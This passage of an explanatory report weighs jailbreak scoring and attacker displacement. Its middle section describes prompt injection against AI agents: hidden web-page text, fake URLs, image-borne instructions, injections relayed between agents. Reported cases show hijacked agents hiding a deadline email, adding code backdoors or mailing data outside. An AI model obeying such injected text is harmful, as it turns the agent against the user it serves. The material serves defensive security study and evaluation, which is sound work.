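Neither the jailbreak nor the guarded model has changed. The later rating on Anthropic's scale would also be 0. The gain would stay above zero if the rival's model did the job less well. Mitchell notes that Anthropic's scale also counts a large saving in expertise, time or money, so a jailbreak still has some value if the available alternative is much more expensive.

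This applies the easiest-route reasoning to a single jailbreak. A developer might choose not to block a jailbreak that scores zero, because every extra block also turns away some legitimate programmers, as the new classifier for Fable 5 shows.

### Who is responsible for the common level?

But every developer can use the same excuse. Suppose two companies' models give attackers the same help for $100, and the next cheapest route costs $600. Of the same 100 attackers, 90 attack. Fixing only one model leaves that number at 90, while fixing both reduces it to 40. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own fix alone would stop no attackers.

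Once one company has fixed its jailbreak, the other's fix is worth the whole 50, so the remaining jailbreak should score higher than before. A scale that measures gain against current alternatives can reflect this if someone rescores the jailbreak. But the first company has to accept more wrong refusals before anyone benefits, with no assurance that the second will follow.

Anthropic counts other, weaker AI models among the existing tools for comparison. It is less clear whether it would count a rival's model that gives the same help only after a jailbreak. If it would, a technique that broke every company's model could score zero for all of them, because each developer could point to the others. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 did not depend on counting jailbroken models, since it said the other models needed no bypass. A shared framework should explicitly exclude jailbroken models from the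 comparison.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring method from a programme that pays for reports of flaws in AI models, treats a widely effective technique as more serious. Its formula is

score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.30 × R + 0.30 × F).

V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models, R the share of harmful subjects the technique can be adapted to, and F the quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and produces answers of 80% quality. It scores 6.95, but would score 8.4 if it affected every vendor and model, and 5.2 if it affected one vendor and two models. The score is therefore higher for weaknesses shared across the industry, but the formula doesn't compare the technique with what attackers can already do, so a high score need not mean much added harm.

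One way to address the problem of responsibility is to use marginal gain only to decide what to fix first, and to hold every developer to a separate minimum, such as the one FAR.AI proposes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. A company could not then excuse its failure by pointing to a competitor's. Anthropic also calls for a common standard and for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

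Techzine doubts that such rules would reach far enough, because American frameworks do not bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. It also suspects Anthropic of writing rules for its own advantage. Anthropic does have an interest, because it had defended Fable 5 by saying that other models gave the same results, and its scale for scoring jailbreaks makes that defence decisive. That interest doesn't make Anthropic's reasoning wrong, but it is a good reason to have someone other than the developer decide which alternatives count.

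A minimum standard helps most when companies can still block the other ways of getting the same help. Once an open-weight model offers that help at the same price, a low score for jailbreaks of the companies' models is accurate. Most of the responsibility then lies with the decision to release the open-weight model, and neither scale rates that decision.

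## Prompt injection in AI agents

Prompt injection lets an attacker turn another person's model against them. Malicious injections on the web have increased, and a simple explanation is that companies gave models tools and private data, which made them worth attacking. People often say instead that attackers moved to prompt injection from jailbreaks, and the timing seems to fit, since the best-defended models became harder to jailbreak over the same period. Someone who can't get past a model's refusals might make that switch, but the two attacks mostly serve different aims.

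### How text on a page becomes an action

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to check their inbox for urgent messages. The agent's software gives the model a single text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, a list of tools and the emails. The model processes all of it in the same way and predicts what comes next, which may be an answer or a command to a tool. If an email contains something that resembles an instruction, the model may follow it by writing a command, which the software then runs with the user's permissions.

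*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a fake marketing email gets an agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. In other tests, instructions in a project's files lead a coding agent to add a backdoor to the program, or text in an advertisement misleads an agent that is operating a website. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this kind of attack "agent hijacking".

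The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need an account with the AI company, so banning accounts doesn't stop them. They often get the agent to do something it is allowed to do, such as sending an email, which is harmful only because the user didn't want it. A classifier trained to spot help with weapons wouldn't block this. The harm from a prompt injection depends mainly on what the agent can access, whereas the harm from a jailbreak depends more on the model's knowledge.

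Someone who wants instructions for a chemical weapon gains little by hijacking a stranger's email assistant. Jailbreaking and prompt injection are closer substitutes for a thief, who could jailbreak a model to get help writing malware or hijack an agent that already has access to the victim's files. If jailbreak defences push anyone towards prompt injection, it is most likely to be fraudsters and data thieves.

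### Old methods on new products

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. At first, researchers mostly assumed that the attacker would be the person typing the prompt. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues examined attacks by someone other than the user in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to the reader, could influence Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page, and they demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools and on applications they had built with GPT-4.

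Greshake and colleagues described several ways to deliver an injection. An attacker can leave it where a model will find it, email it to the victim, or trick the victim into pasting it. The attacker can also hide it in an image. The possible harms included stolen data, false summaries, and injections that spread from one email assistant to the next. They blamed companies for rushing to connect language models to other software without adequate safeguards. Bing Chat, plugins for ChatGPT and Microsoft's office assistants had all appeared within a few months of ChatGPT's release.

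Several attacks discovered in 2025 applied these ideas to AI browsers, which can act on the pages they display. The Hacker News' *ChatGPT Atlas Browser Can Be Tricked by Fake URLs* (2025) reports that the security company NeuralTrust got OpenAI's Atlas browser to treat text disguised as a web address as a command from the user. An attacker could put the text behind a "Copy link" button and wait for someone to paste it. Greshake and colleagues had already described an attack that relied on users pasting text copied from a hostile site. The browser company Brave showed that faint text in an image could also carry an injection, which Greshake and colleagues had already demonstrated.

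These were demonstrations by security companies. In 2026, researchers also began to measure the injections that people had planted on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one affected page in 100,000. Most of the injections came from a few templates, and about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code.

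Some people planted the instructions to improve a company's reputation, some to protect their content from AI systems, and others to disrupt those systems or influence hiring software. Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 experiments on 13 models. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when given the page as plain text. Models complied less often when given a version that kept the page's structure.

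Google reported similar results in April 2026 from a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the matches, and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to promote a business, or instructions meant to keep AI systems away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but Google found little use of the more advanced methods researchers had published. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found injections on live websites that month.

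### Displaced attackers or new exposure

The scans mostly found website owners promoting themselves, playing jokes or keeping AI systems off their pages. If blocked jailbreakers were behind the growth in injections, many of the injections would probably seek what jailbreakers want. A shop owner who wants an assistant to recommend the shop was probably never trying to jailbreak a chatbot. These website owners have a reason to write injections only because AI systems now read their pages.

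The early history is also evidence against displacement. Greshake and colleagues published their attacks when simple jailbreaks still worked on leading models, two years before Anthropic's first public test of its classifiers. Strong jailbreak defences therefore can't have led to the discovery of this kind of attack, though they could have made it more popular later.

The evidence of growing exposure is more direct. The UK AI Security Institute found that people increasingly trust agents with high-stakes tasks, such as transferring assets. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 62% of organisations were experimenting with agents. Google expects more attacks for two reasons that don't depend on jailbreaks becoming harder: capable agents are more valuable targets, and attackers can use agents to automate their own work.

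Exposure can increase the number of successful attacks even while models become harder to hijack. That number is

items read by agents × share containing an injection × success rate.

Suppose agents read ten times as many web pages and emails as before, the share containing an injection stays the same, and the injections' success rate falls from 8% to 2%. The number of successful injections still rises to 10 × 2/8 = 2.5 times what it was, even though no attacker has switched from another kind of attack.

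The evidence supports new exposure as the main cause but doesn't rule out some displacement. Nobody has tracked whether people refused by a chatbot later wrote injections. The scans cover public web pages, but a data thief might prefer to target a particular company by email. Google's archive also leaves out most social media. If thieves have moved from jailbreaks to injections, researchers could have missed much of their activity.

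### What fifteen attacks can show

Gray Swan's public Frontier Hazard Tracker includes a prompt injection test, which places malicious instructions in outside content and checks whether the model follows them. The test draws on Gray Swan's earlier work with human red teamers. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers compromising it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Gemini 4 Carbon followed at 2.5%, and Anthropic's models were close behind. The figure for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%.

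UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes these figures as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. They are therefore much higher than the success rate of a single attack. If every attack has the same probability p of success and the attacks are independent, the probability that at least one of n attacks succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For Argon, setting this equal to 0.023 with n = 15 gives p ≈ 0.16%. The table shows the same calculation for two other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose result comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Only the second column contains reported results.

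| Model | Compromised within 15 attacks | Implied rate per attack | Within 100 attacks | Attacks for at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 0.16% | 14% | about 450 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 6.7% | 99.9% | 10 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | 17.4% | over 99.9% | 4 |

Fifteen attacks are enough to separate Argon from Nemotron, but they provide little evidence about what happens after hundreds, where the independence assumption matters most. If 2.3% of situations were vulnerable to almost any attack and the rest were safe from all of them, Argon's figure would stay at 2.3% however often the attacker tried. If attackers learned from their failures, their later attempts would succeed more often than the first 15, and the figure would be higher than independence would predict.

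Results for Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues suggest that real successes cluster. Participants made about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, and 0.5% succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, equally likely to succeed and evenly spread, each scenario would have had about 324 of them. Attackers would then have succeeded at least once in

1 − 0.995³²⁴ ≈ 80%

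of the scenarios, or about 30. They actually succeeded in 13. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, although participants also put more effort into some than others. Calculations that assume independence can therefore overstate the risk in any one situation.

Clustering is less reassuring for a company with many users. Even if the attacks' outcomes aren't independent, Argon's average success rate per attack must be at least 2.3%/15, or about 0.15%. A million encounters with attacks as good as those in the test would therefore produce at least 1,500 hijacks on average. If all the encounters were with the same page, the actual number could be close to zero or far above that average, because copies of a model tend to react to the same text in similar ways.

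Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it rates. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it has a published policy on conflicts of interest. The tracker is still useful because the companies' own figures are hard to compare. VentureBeat found in 2026 that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of agent use and for repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on one kind of agent use. Google had published no such results for Gemini 3.

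### Attacks by the public

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute had earlier run a public competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). For a month in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, competing for $171,800 in prizes. The agents worked with simulated tools in 44 scenarios, including shopping and healthcare. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded against every model, getting an agent to break its rules more than 62,000 times.

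The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attempt made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. These rates are high partly because every selected attack had already worked on at least one model.

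Participants could attack the agent directly, as its user, or indirectly, through data it read. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. Indirect attacks also succeeded more often when the aim was to get prohibited content, the aim closest to that of a jailbreak (15.9% against 4.8%). This is the best evidence that a blocked jailbreaker might benefit from changing method, for example by putting the request in a document for their own agent to read. But the scenarios for the two kinds of attack were not matched, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

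The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues covered only indirect attacks. It drew 464 participants, who made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and usually leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker would often lack. But they had only one turn to influence the agent, so they couldn't adapt to its response within the same conversation.

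One participant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that worked on the strongest models also tended to work on weaker ones. When the organisers reran a sample of attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% succeeded against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, also highlights this pattern. An attacker who develops an injection for the best-defended agent can therefore use it widely, but one who practises on weak models may have to start again to attack stronger ones.

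### Training a model to ignore injected text

Developers can train models to give the user's instructions priority over any in outside content, and this seems to have helped. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that injection success rates fell during 2025, although sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Google's newer Gemini 4 models later led Gray Swan's tracker, though that was a different test.

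Greater capability again seems to have helped little. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded slightly less often against models with higher scores on the GPQA science test, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and could have been due to chance. They think a developer's methods matter more. A defence that stops existing attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it, and Nasr and colleagues defeated several trained defences this way. Kolter warns that attackers now use long passages resembling computer code, which models can mistake for real instructions.

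Training reduces the chance that a model follows injected text but doesn't limit the harm when it does. If an agent can transfer money, one mistake may be enough to cause a loss. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), Google's security team describes prompt injection as a problem without a one-time fix.

### Why SQL injection had a better fix

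Databases once had a similar problem. SQL is a language for giving instructions to a database, and a website might build an SQL command that included text a visitor had typed into a form. If the visitor typed SQL instead of a name, the database could run it. Attackers used this to steal or change entire databases.

The fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query, in which the developer sends the database a fixed command with gaps for the visitor's data and supplies the data separately. The database never interprets the data as part of the command. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. That decline shows that the fix worked against SQL injection, but not whether the attackers gave up or moved to other flaws.

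David C argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, so a developer can keep them apart. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Marking some of that text as data may influence the prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that the model won't follow instructions in it.

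He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its special permissions. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable, so he advises limiting what they can do. One simple rule is that a model reading text from someone should have no more permissions than that person. An agent that reads emails from strangers would have no access to sensitive tools. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a task, he suggests not using a language model for it.

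### Limiting what injected text can cause

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, takes the boundary out of the model and puts it in the surrounding software. It develops an earlier proposal by Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and when.
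2. A quarantined model reads outside content and can summarise it or extract information, but can't use tools.
3. The software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before every use of a tool.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. The program already contains the steps for finding the notes, summarising them and sending the summary. An injection in the notes can't add a step that sends them to someone else, because the privileged model never reads the notes. The injection might still change data that the program uses, such as an address taken from the notes. The security rules are meant to stop this, for instance by forbidding the agent to send private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

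The separation doesn't protect the content of the summary. An injection could still get the quarantined model to write a false summary, which the agent would then send to the right person. CaMeL suits tasks that the privileged model can plan in advance, but if a user asks an agent to do whatever an email says, the email has to influence the choice of actions.

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo test while completing a similar share of ordinary tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Peters-Gill and colleagues extended the test to groups of agents that give each other tasks. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. These experiments ran without the optional security rules, so they measure only the benefit of separating the plan from outside content.

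*INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL-style control on agents that issue commands directly to a computer, and attacks succeeded about as often with it as without it. Training the model was the only added defence that measurably improved security. The paper warns against applying the CaMeL result to every version of the design, since the version tested only checked commands and did not reproduce the full design. Organisations therefore can't assume that a design will keep its guarantees after someone adapts it to a different kind of agent.

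The full design also uses more tokens and makes agents slower. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL raised average times from 11 to 165 seconds on a Gemini model and from 14 to 105 seconds on a Llama model. Both papers promote competing defences, so independent measurements would be useful. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a total cost of $5.40 for 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each. Extra checks on what appeared on the screen raised the cost to $11.57.

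Even when every agent uses CaMeL, attackers may be able to exploit the messages agents send each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked a second agent for information about job applicants, then told a third to send a summary to a colleague. They put an injection in the applicant database. The coordinator and the second agent treated it as data, but the coordinator included it in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The third agent sent the summary to the colleague and to an outside address.

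One defence sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. With this change, no attacks in the extended AgentDojo test succeeded. The agents completed fewer ordinary tasks, but the loss was modest with the strongest models.

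## Crime prevention and airport screening

Nobody can count the people who leave a chatbot after a refusal and find help elsewhere. Criminologists can measure displacement more easily because police record where and when many crimes happen, and their studies have mostly found less of it than people expected. Economists who studied terrorism found more displacement than the criminologists did.

Cornish and Clarke argued that blocked offenders switch to another crime only if it is worth the risk and effort. The earlier expectation that they would simply go elsewhere assumed a fixed drive to offend. The criminologist Nick Tilley supports Cornish and Clarke's view with a thought experiment. If everyone removed their locks and alarms, crime would presumably rise, so they must be preventing some of it now.

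In interviews that Bennett and Wright published in 1984, 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped a burglary. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. They may have offended again later, but the answers are hard to reconcile with a fixed drive to offend.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, proposed a simple way to compare what a protected area gains with what its neighbours lose. It needs crime counts from three areas: the target area A, the surrounding area B, and a control area C that the measure should not affect. With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after it, the weighted displacement quotient is

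WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀).

Dividing by C removes changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose crime in C stays at 1,000 while A falls from 200 to 120 and B rises from 100 to 130. Then

WDQ = (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.12 − 0.20) = −0.375.

There are 80 fewer crimes in area A and 30 more in neighbouring area B, so the measure moved about three eighths of the crimes to B and prevented the other 50.

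The crime trend in the control area can change the quotient a great deal. If crimes in C had fallen to 900, the same counts for A and B would give a quotient of about −0.67. The fall in C would suggest that crime was falling generally, so we would expect 90 crimes in B, not the 130 recorded, and a drop to 180 in A even without the intervention.

A quotient between −1 and 0 means that displacement cancelled part of the gain. Below −1, the surrounding area lost more than the target area gained, so the intervention did harm overall. A value above 0 indicates a diffusion of benefits, and a value above 1 means that the surrounding area improved more than the target area. These interpretations hold only if crime in A fell relative to C. If it rose, the denominator would be positive, and a rise in B would look like a diffusion of benefits.

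*Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing* (Cahill, 2011) applied the measure to five American public housing projects that were being rebuilt. Cahill drew two rings around each site, one reaching 1,000 feet and the other covering the next 1,000. The Washington sites consistently showed a diffusion of benefits, whereas some of the quotients for Milwaukee indicated displacement. Cahill recommends the quotient to officials who need a quick answer, but warns that it is only descriptive. Bowers and Johnson designed it to detect possible displacement, not to measure its exact size.

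The quotient also comes without a margin of error, and chance matters more as the surrounding area gets larger. If crimes occur independently, the difference between two counts that each average 100 typically varies by about √200 ≈ 14, so a rise of 30 would stand out. In a surrounding area with 1,000 crimes, the difference varies by about √2,000 ≈ 45, and the same rise would be easy to miss.

An AI company has the figures for A at best, so it can't calculate the quotient for jailbreaks.

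### What 102 evaluations found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to reform offenders. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 provided some evidence on displacement or diffusion of benefits. Several looked for more than one form of these effects, giving 574 observations in total. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

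The overall results are nearly tied, but those for a change of place differ from those for the other forms. The table uses the breakdown in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, which covers 572 of the observations. The last row combines every form except a change of place.

| What offenders might change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
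| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All except place | 300 | 84 (28%) | 52 (17%) |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only when researchers looked at nearby places. For each of the other forms, displacement was more common, although some of the numbers are small. Jailbreaking has no equivalent of nearby places, and the forms that matter most for AI are changes of method, target and provider. Only 49 observations concerned a change of method. The review is therefore less reassuring about jailbreaks than its headline figures suggest.

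These percentages show how often displacement appeared, not how many crimes moved. For 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare the size of the effects on nearby places with the overall gain. Where crime moved, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved. An evaluation of the New Deal for Communities, a British community development programme, had even more favourable results, with a diffusion of benefits in 23% of 383 surrounding zones and displacement in 2%.

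The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and that the figures are only a general guide. A rise in crime nearby can be consistent with displacement but have another cause. After police closed a marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, people claimed that it had moved to another market, but that market sold heroin and none of the former marijuana dealers worked there.

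Evaluations can also miss displacement, and that error is harder to correct. The Center notes that offenders may move to places that don't share their data, or to offences that victims seldom report or police seldom detect, such as shoplifting and internet fraud. An evaluation would then record no displacement even though the offenders were as active as before.

### Police at hot spots

Most evaluations look for displacement as an afterthought. They are designed to detect the main effect, so they are often poor at detecting what happens nearby. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement* illustrates this problem with an experiment on police patrols in Minneapolis, and calls for studies designed from the start to measure displacement and diffusion.

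Weisburd and colleagues published such a study in 2006, based on work in Jersey City, New Jersey. Police targeted a street drug market and a street prostitution market for six months, mostly with conventional enforcement. Researchers tracked drug dealing and prostitution over nine months and adjusted their counts for citywide trends in calls to the police. The two surrounding areas improved along with the targets, and general disorder in those surrounding areas also fell. In interviews, offenders gave reasons for not moving elsewhere, including the danger of working in an area that other offenders controlled.

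The interviews make the finding more persuasive than the counts alone, because they explain why people didn't move. But the study covered only two sites, and police had not chosen them at random. The researchers had planned to include a burglary hot spot, but dropped it because police did too little there. Burglars might have moved more readily than dealers and prostitutes, who need customers to know where to find them and may face rivals defending nearby corners.

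Many other studies have tested policing at hot spots, small places such as a street corner or a block where crime is concentrated. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) combined 65 studies containing 78 tests. Of the studies, 27 chose at random which places got extra policing, and 38 used other comparison groups. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests. Where researchers had measured the surrounding areas, the benefits were more likely to spread there than crime was to move there.

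The average fall in crime was small by the measure that Braga and colleagues used, and smaller in the randomised studies than in the others. Braga and Weisburd (2020) argue in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime* that the usual statistic, Cohen's d, is misleading for studies of places and ranks them in the wrong order. They estimate an average reduction of 16% using a measure based on relative changes in crime rates.

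As exceptions, Braga and colleagues mention recent studies that found no effect, an increase in crime, or modest displacement. In a randomised trial in Philadelphia, police patrolled half of 120 violent hot spots on foot for 12 weeks. *A location discrete choice model of crime* reports that the patrols prevented 53 violent crimes after allowing for displacement. The same paper describes a review of 20 studies of policing in larger areas, which found no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

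Most of this evidence covers the streets right around the target over a period of months. *Police stops to reduce crime*, a meta-analysis of pedestrian stops, found a 13% reduction in crime using nine studies, but only four studies had measured whether crime moved nearby. Researchers have good evidence that crime doesn't automatically move to nearby streets, but they know much less about whether offenders travel further or do something else instead.

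### Immobilisers and older cars

Car theft is a better test of whether offenders switch targets, because researchers can identify protected and unprotected cars in the same streets. An immobiliser is an electronic device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. The European Union required one in every new car from 1998, but thieves could still target older cars that didn't have one.

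Comparing cars that have immobilisers with older cars that don't would exaggerate the benefit if thieves switched to the older cars. Suppose there are 1,000 cars of each kind, and thieves used to steal ten from each group. Immobilisers cut thefts of protected cars to two, but thieves then steal four more of the unprotected cars, or 14 in total. A protected car is now 86% less likely to be stolen than an unprotected one, but total thefts have fallen by only 20%, from 20 to 16.

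van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, allowed for this when they studied car theft in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008. The European rule made the device's presence depend on when the manufacturer built the car, so they could separate its effect from differences between models. Their estimate is that immobilisers halved the probability of theft on average. This includes both the protection of cars with the device and the displacement of thefts to cars without it.

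Unlike protection that each owner chooses, the rule gradually removed the thieves' easiest alternative, because owners scrapped more of the unprotected cars every year. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard for leading AI developers would also remove easy alternatives, but people could keep using existing copies of open-weight models, which don't wear out as cars do.

Thieves could also switch to stealing the original key, perhaps by breaking into the owner's house. Car theft figures should already include the loss of the car, but they would not include the burglary or the greater danger to people who are at home when it happens. A fall in car theft could therefore overstate the fall in total harm.

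IEEE Spectrum's *Security Researchers Crack Popular Anti-Theft Protection for Cars* describes how researchers from Radboud University and the University of Birmingham broke the encryption in a widely used immobiliser, in some cases with only a laptop and a few minutes. This shows that a new method of theft was possible, but not how many thieves used it. Car theft had halved even though immobilisers could be beaten, which suggests that many thieves lacked the skill or the incentive to try.

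### Metal detectors and terrorism

American airports introduced metal detectors for passengers in January 1973. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist William Landes found in 1978 that far fewer hijackings followed. But a study that counts only hijackings can't show whether would-be hijackers switched to other kinds of attack.

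Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked at several kinds of attack together. They used quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988, which gives 20 quarters before the detectors and 64 after them. Their method, vector autoregression with intervention analysis, predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of every kind. With only two kinds and one earlier quarter, the equation for hijackings would be

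Hₜ = a + b × Hₜ₋₁ + c × Kₜ₋₁ + d × Sₜ + error.

H is the number of hijackings, K is the number of kidnappings and t is the quarter. S is 0 before screening began and 1 afterwards, so d measures the immediate change when screening began. Kidnappings have a separate equation with its own value of d. If d is negative for hijackings and positive for kidnappings, terrorists appear to have substituted kidnappings for hijackings.

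Including past attacks matters because terrorism comes in waves, which a simple comparison of averages could mistake for an effect of the policy. It also separates immediate effects from later ones. Suppose screening prevents four hijackings a quarter at once (d = −4) and half of any change carries over to the next quarter (b = 0.5). Leaving kidnappings aside, the reduction grows over time to

4 / (1 − 0.5) = 8

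hijackings a quarter.

The metal detectors reduced hijackings, and incidents involving diplomats fell too. But *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* also reports increases in kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers occupy a building and hold hostages. Some kinds of attack were therefore substitutes, so suppressing one encouraged another. Others were complements and fell together, which resembles a diffusion of benefits.

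Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) had earlier analysed four policies and judged metal detectors the most successful. Both conclusions can be right, since a policy can do better than the alternatives and still lose part of its benefit to substitution.

Sandler thinks some of the substitution made matters worse. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), he concluded that terrorists who switched from attacking protected facilities to attacking people may have carried out fewer recorded attacks but harmed people more. Criminologists call this malign displacement, and it would look like an improvement in a simple count of attacks.

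The evidence for substitution is weaker than the evidence that hijackings fell. Screening began on a single date, and the model has no equivalent of control area C, which here would be a place where terrorists faced no new obstacle. Any other lasting change around the start of 1973 would therefore affect the estimate of d. A sudden fall in the attacks that screening was meant to stop is unlikely to be a coincidence, but a rise in kidnappings has many more possible causes, including political conflicts unrelated to airports.

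Later assessments also distinguish between reducing hijackings and reducing terrorism as a whole. A systematic review, summarised by Public Safety Canada, found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure. It reported that metal detectors reduce hijackings but may displace terrorism into other forms, such as assassinations. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime-prevention evidence, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings, not terrorism as a whole.

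### Why terrorists may move more than thieves

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing names three things that make displacement likely: strong motivation, familiarity with other ways to offend, and nearby opportunities. Career criminals and people who steal to pay for an addiction are more likely to switch than opportunists. The Center doubts that a casual shoplifter would travel to a distant supermarket because the local one had improved its security.

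Terrorist groups are at the committed end of this range. Enders compares them to firms trying to get the most from limited resources. Suppose a group can afford 12 operations a year, split equally between hijackings and kidnappings, which cost the same. If screening makes hijackings too expensive, the group can spend its whole budget on kidnappings and still carry out 12 operations. A burglar who gives up for the day has no such budget to use up and may do something legal instead.

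Some measures are less likely to displace attacks. In the same example, if the authorities seize half the group's money, it can afford only six operations, whichever kind it chooses. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) separates defensive measures, which increase the resources an attack needs or reduce its chance of success, from offensive ones, which aim to capture or kill terrorists. It also describes policies that reduce the resources needed for non-violent action. Metal detectors are defensive and protect against only some kinds of attack.

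The offenders' skills and alternatives support the same conclusion. Terrorists were already kidnapping and assassinating people before 1973, so those who stopped hijacking had methods to copy and many unguarded targets. To move, the drug dealers in Jersey City would have had to enter someone else's territory. Car thieves could look for older cars, but the supply was shrinking.

Part of the contrast may come from what the researchers measured. The hot-spot studies mostly covered nearby streets for a few months, whereas Enders and Sandler compared different kinds of attack over 21 years. If they had counted only crimes near airports, they would have missed the kidnappings. In Guerette and Bowers's review, displacement was more common than diffusion when offenders could change something other than place. Terrorists probably switch targets or methods more readily than ordinary offenders, but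 the studies' different scopes make the gap look larger than it is.

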